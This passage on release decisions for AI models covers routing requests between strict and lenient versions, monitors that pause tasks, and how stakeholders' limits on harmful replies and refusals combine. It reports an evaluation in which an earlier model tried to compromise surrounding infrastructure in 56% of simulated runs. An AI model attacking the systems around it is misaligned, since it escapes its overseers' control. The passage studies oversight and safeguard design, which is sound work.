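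The release of GPT-6 Astra combined several kinds of routing. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got access first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Accounts it considers higher-risk get a configuration that refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests. If a monitor detects possible misbehaviour during a task in ChatGPT or Codex, it can pause the task and ask the user to review the action.

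Anthropic has used similar ideas. Its policy updates page describes plans from 2024 for a small model to scan conversations with little compute and pass suspicious ones to a larger model for detailed analysis (Anthropic, 2026). The company also planned to adjust its safeguards for vetted users with a legitimate need.

OpenAI tested some of Astra's configurations separately. The published results on writing exploits came from the version for trusted cybersecurity users, and OpenAI ran one test of whether the model would attack the surrounding infrastructure without the usual cyber safeguards in place. The release decision covered the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI therefore approved a system of rules about who could use which configuration, rather than a lottery or each component alone. The decision did not set the share of traffic each configuration would handle.

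Routing by request can succeed where every random mixture fails. In the chatbot example, no mixture satisfies both the hospital and a regulator who caps harmful replies at 0.3%. Now suppose a filter flags 90% of risky prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and the developer sends flagged requests to the strict version and the rest to the lenient one. If each version performs equally well on flagged and unflagged requests, the rates in percent are

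$$\text{harmful replies: } 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.28, \qquad \text{refusals: } 0.05 \times 12 + 0.95 \times 2 = 2.5.$$

Both the regulator and the hospital would accept this, but the margin is thin. The prompts that the filter misses may be unusually deceptive, and if the lenient version gave harmful replies to more than 1.2% of them, the total would exceed the regulator's limit. Even if a proof rules out every random mixture, the developer may not need a better model, because a filter may be enough. The filtered system is a new version, so the developer has to measure its rates directly.

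Routing by customer can also remove a conflict. Suppose the hospital sends 20% of all risky prompts and cares only about refusals of its own staff's requests. The developer can give the hospital only the lenient version, which has a refusal rate of 2%. The average rate of harmful replies stays within the safety team's original limit of 0.5% if at least 78.1% of the other customers' conversations go to the strict version. The hospital's staff would then get harmful replies more often than other users, so the arrangement works only if the hospital accepts this.

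A developer needs a single mixture for everyone only when several stakeholders have conditions on the same traffic and the developer cannot usefully separate the requests. This may rarely happen at companies that already sort users and requests.

### Which approvals depend on averages

Limits on refusals and interruptions fit the average-score rule best. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the safeguards would block some legitimate security work. A customer could reasonably limit the share of its harmless requests that the system refuses or delays, and that share is an average over the versions the customer uses.

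OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one behavior that suits an average limit and another for which a reviewer might insist on zero incidents. When given disguised requests for forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. If a reviewer required an average refusal rate of 90%, a mixture of the two would need at least 95.4% Astra to pass. In simulated tests without production safeguards, Sol tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time and Astra never did. A reviewer who tolerated no such attempts would in effect veto any mixture that included Sol.

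Even a 90% refusal rate may not be an adequate limit when attackers can try again. Averages suit capability thresholds even less, because a model that can build a working attack on a well-protected system keeps that ability even if it receives only a small part of the traffic. Accordingly, OpenAI requires safeguards for any system that crosses a threshold, and Anthropic assesses each relevant model in its Risk Reports, though it may group similar ones.

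Some reviews take place before the developer has any policies to mix. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that any frontier training run using reinforcement learning should need structured safety documentation to continue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes further safeguards for research, internal use and external release. During training, staff should pause an activity if they cannot rule out a critical security violation within 30 minutes of an alert. A model that fails at one of these stages may never reach the developer's menu.

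The practical order for a developer is to put each version through the reviews that act as vetoes, remove those that fail, and then search for a mixture of the rest. That search is likely to involve customers and operations teams with limits on refusals, errors, delays or cost. Choo and colleagues' method fits this later stage better than the high-stakes release gates they present it for.

### How many questions a reason can replace

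Reviewers in these procedures rarely say only "reject". Anthropic asks external reviewers to explain where they disagree with a Risk Report and to recommend ways to reduce the risks. OpenAI named the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse. Such information can reduce the number of questions needed by more than a better search method would.

With ten versions and a precision of 0.01, LearnHyperplane needs up to 145 questions to learn one stakeholder's boundary. If the stakeholder names the test it uses, and the developer knows each version's score on that test, only the bar is unknown. The bar has at most 100 possible values, so seven questions are enough. If the stakeholder also discloses the bar, the developer can calculate the acceptance region and needs one question to confirm the final mixture. For ten stakeholders, the total falls from 1,450 questions to 70 if they name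 their tests, or to ten if they also disclose their bars.

Some reasons don't provide a bar or test score from which to write an inequality, but they still help the developer. If a reviewer objects that the evidence cannot rule out sabotage, or that a safeguard is too easy to bypass, the developer learns that changing the traffic shares is unlikely to help and can work on the evidence or the safeguard instead. With only accept/reject answers, it might try many mixtures before reaching the same conclusion.

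Reasons are even more valuable because each answer takes time. With only an old and a new version, LearnHyperplane needs 17 questions per stakeholder at a precision of 0.01. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If its executives needed a full report to answer each question, the search would take between four and nine years, but the company revised its policy eight times in less than three years. The executives could answer hypothetical questions about mixtures much faster, but with less evidence. One report with the relevant test, each version's score and the limit could replace all 17 questions.
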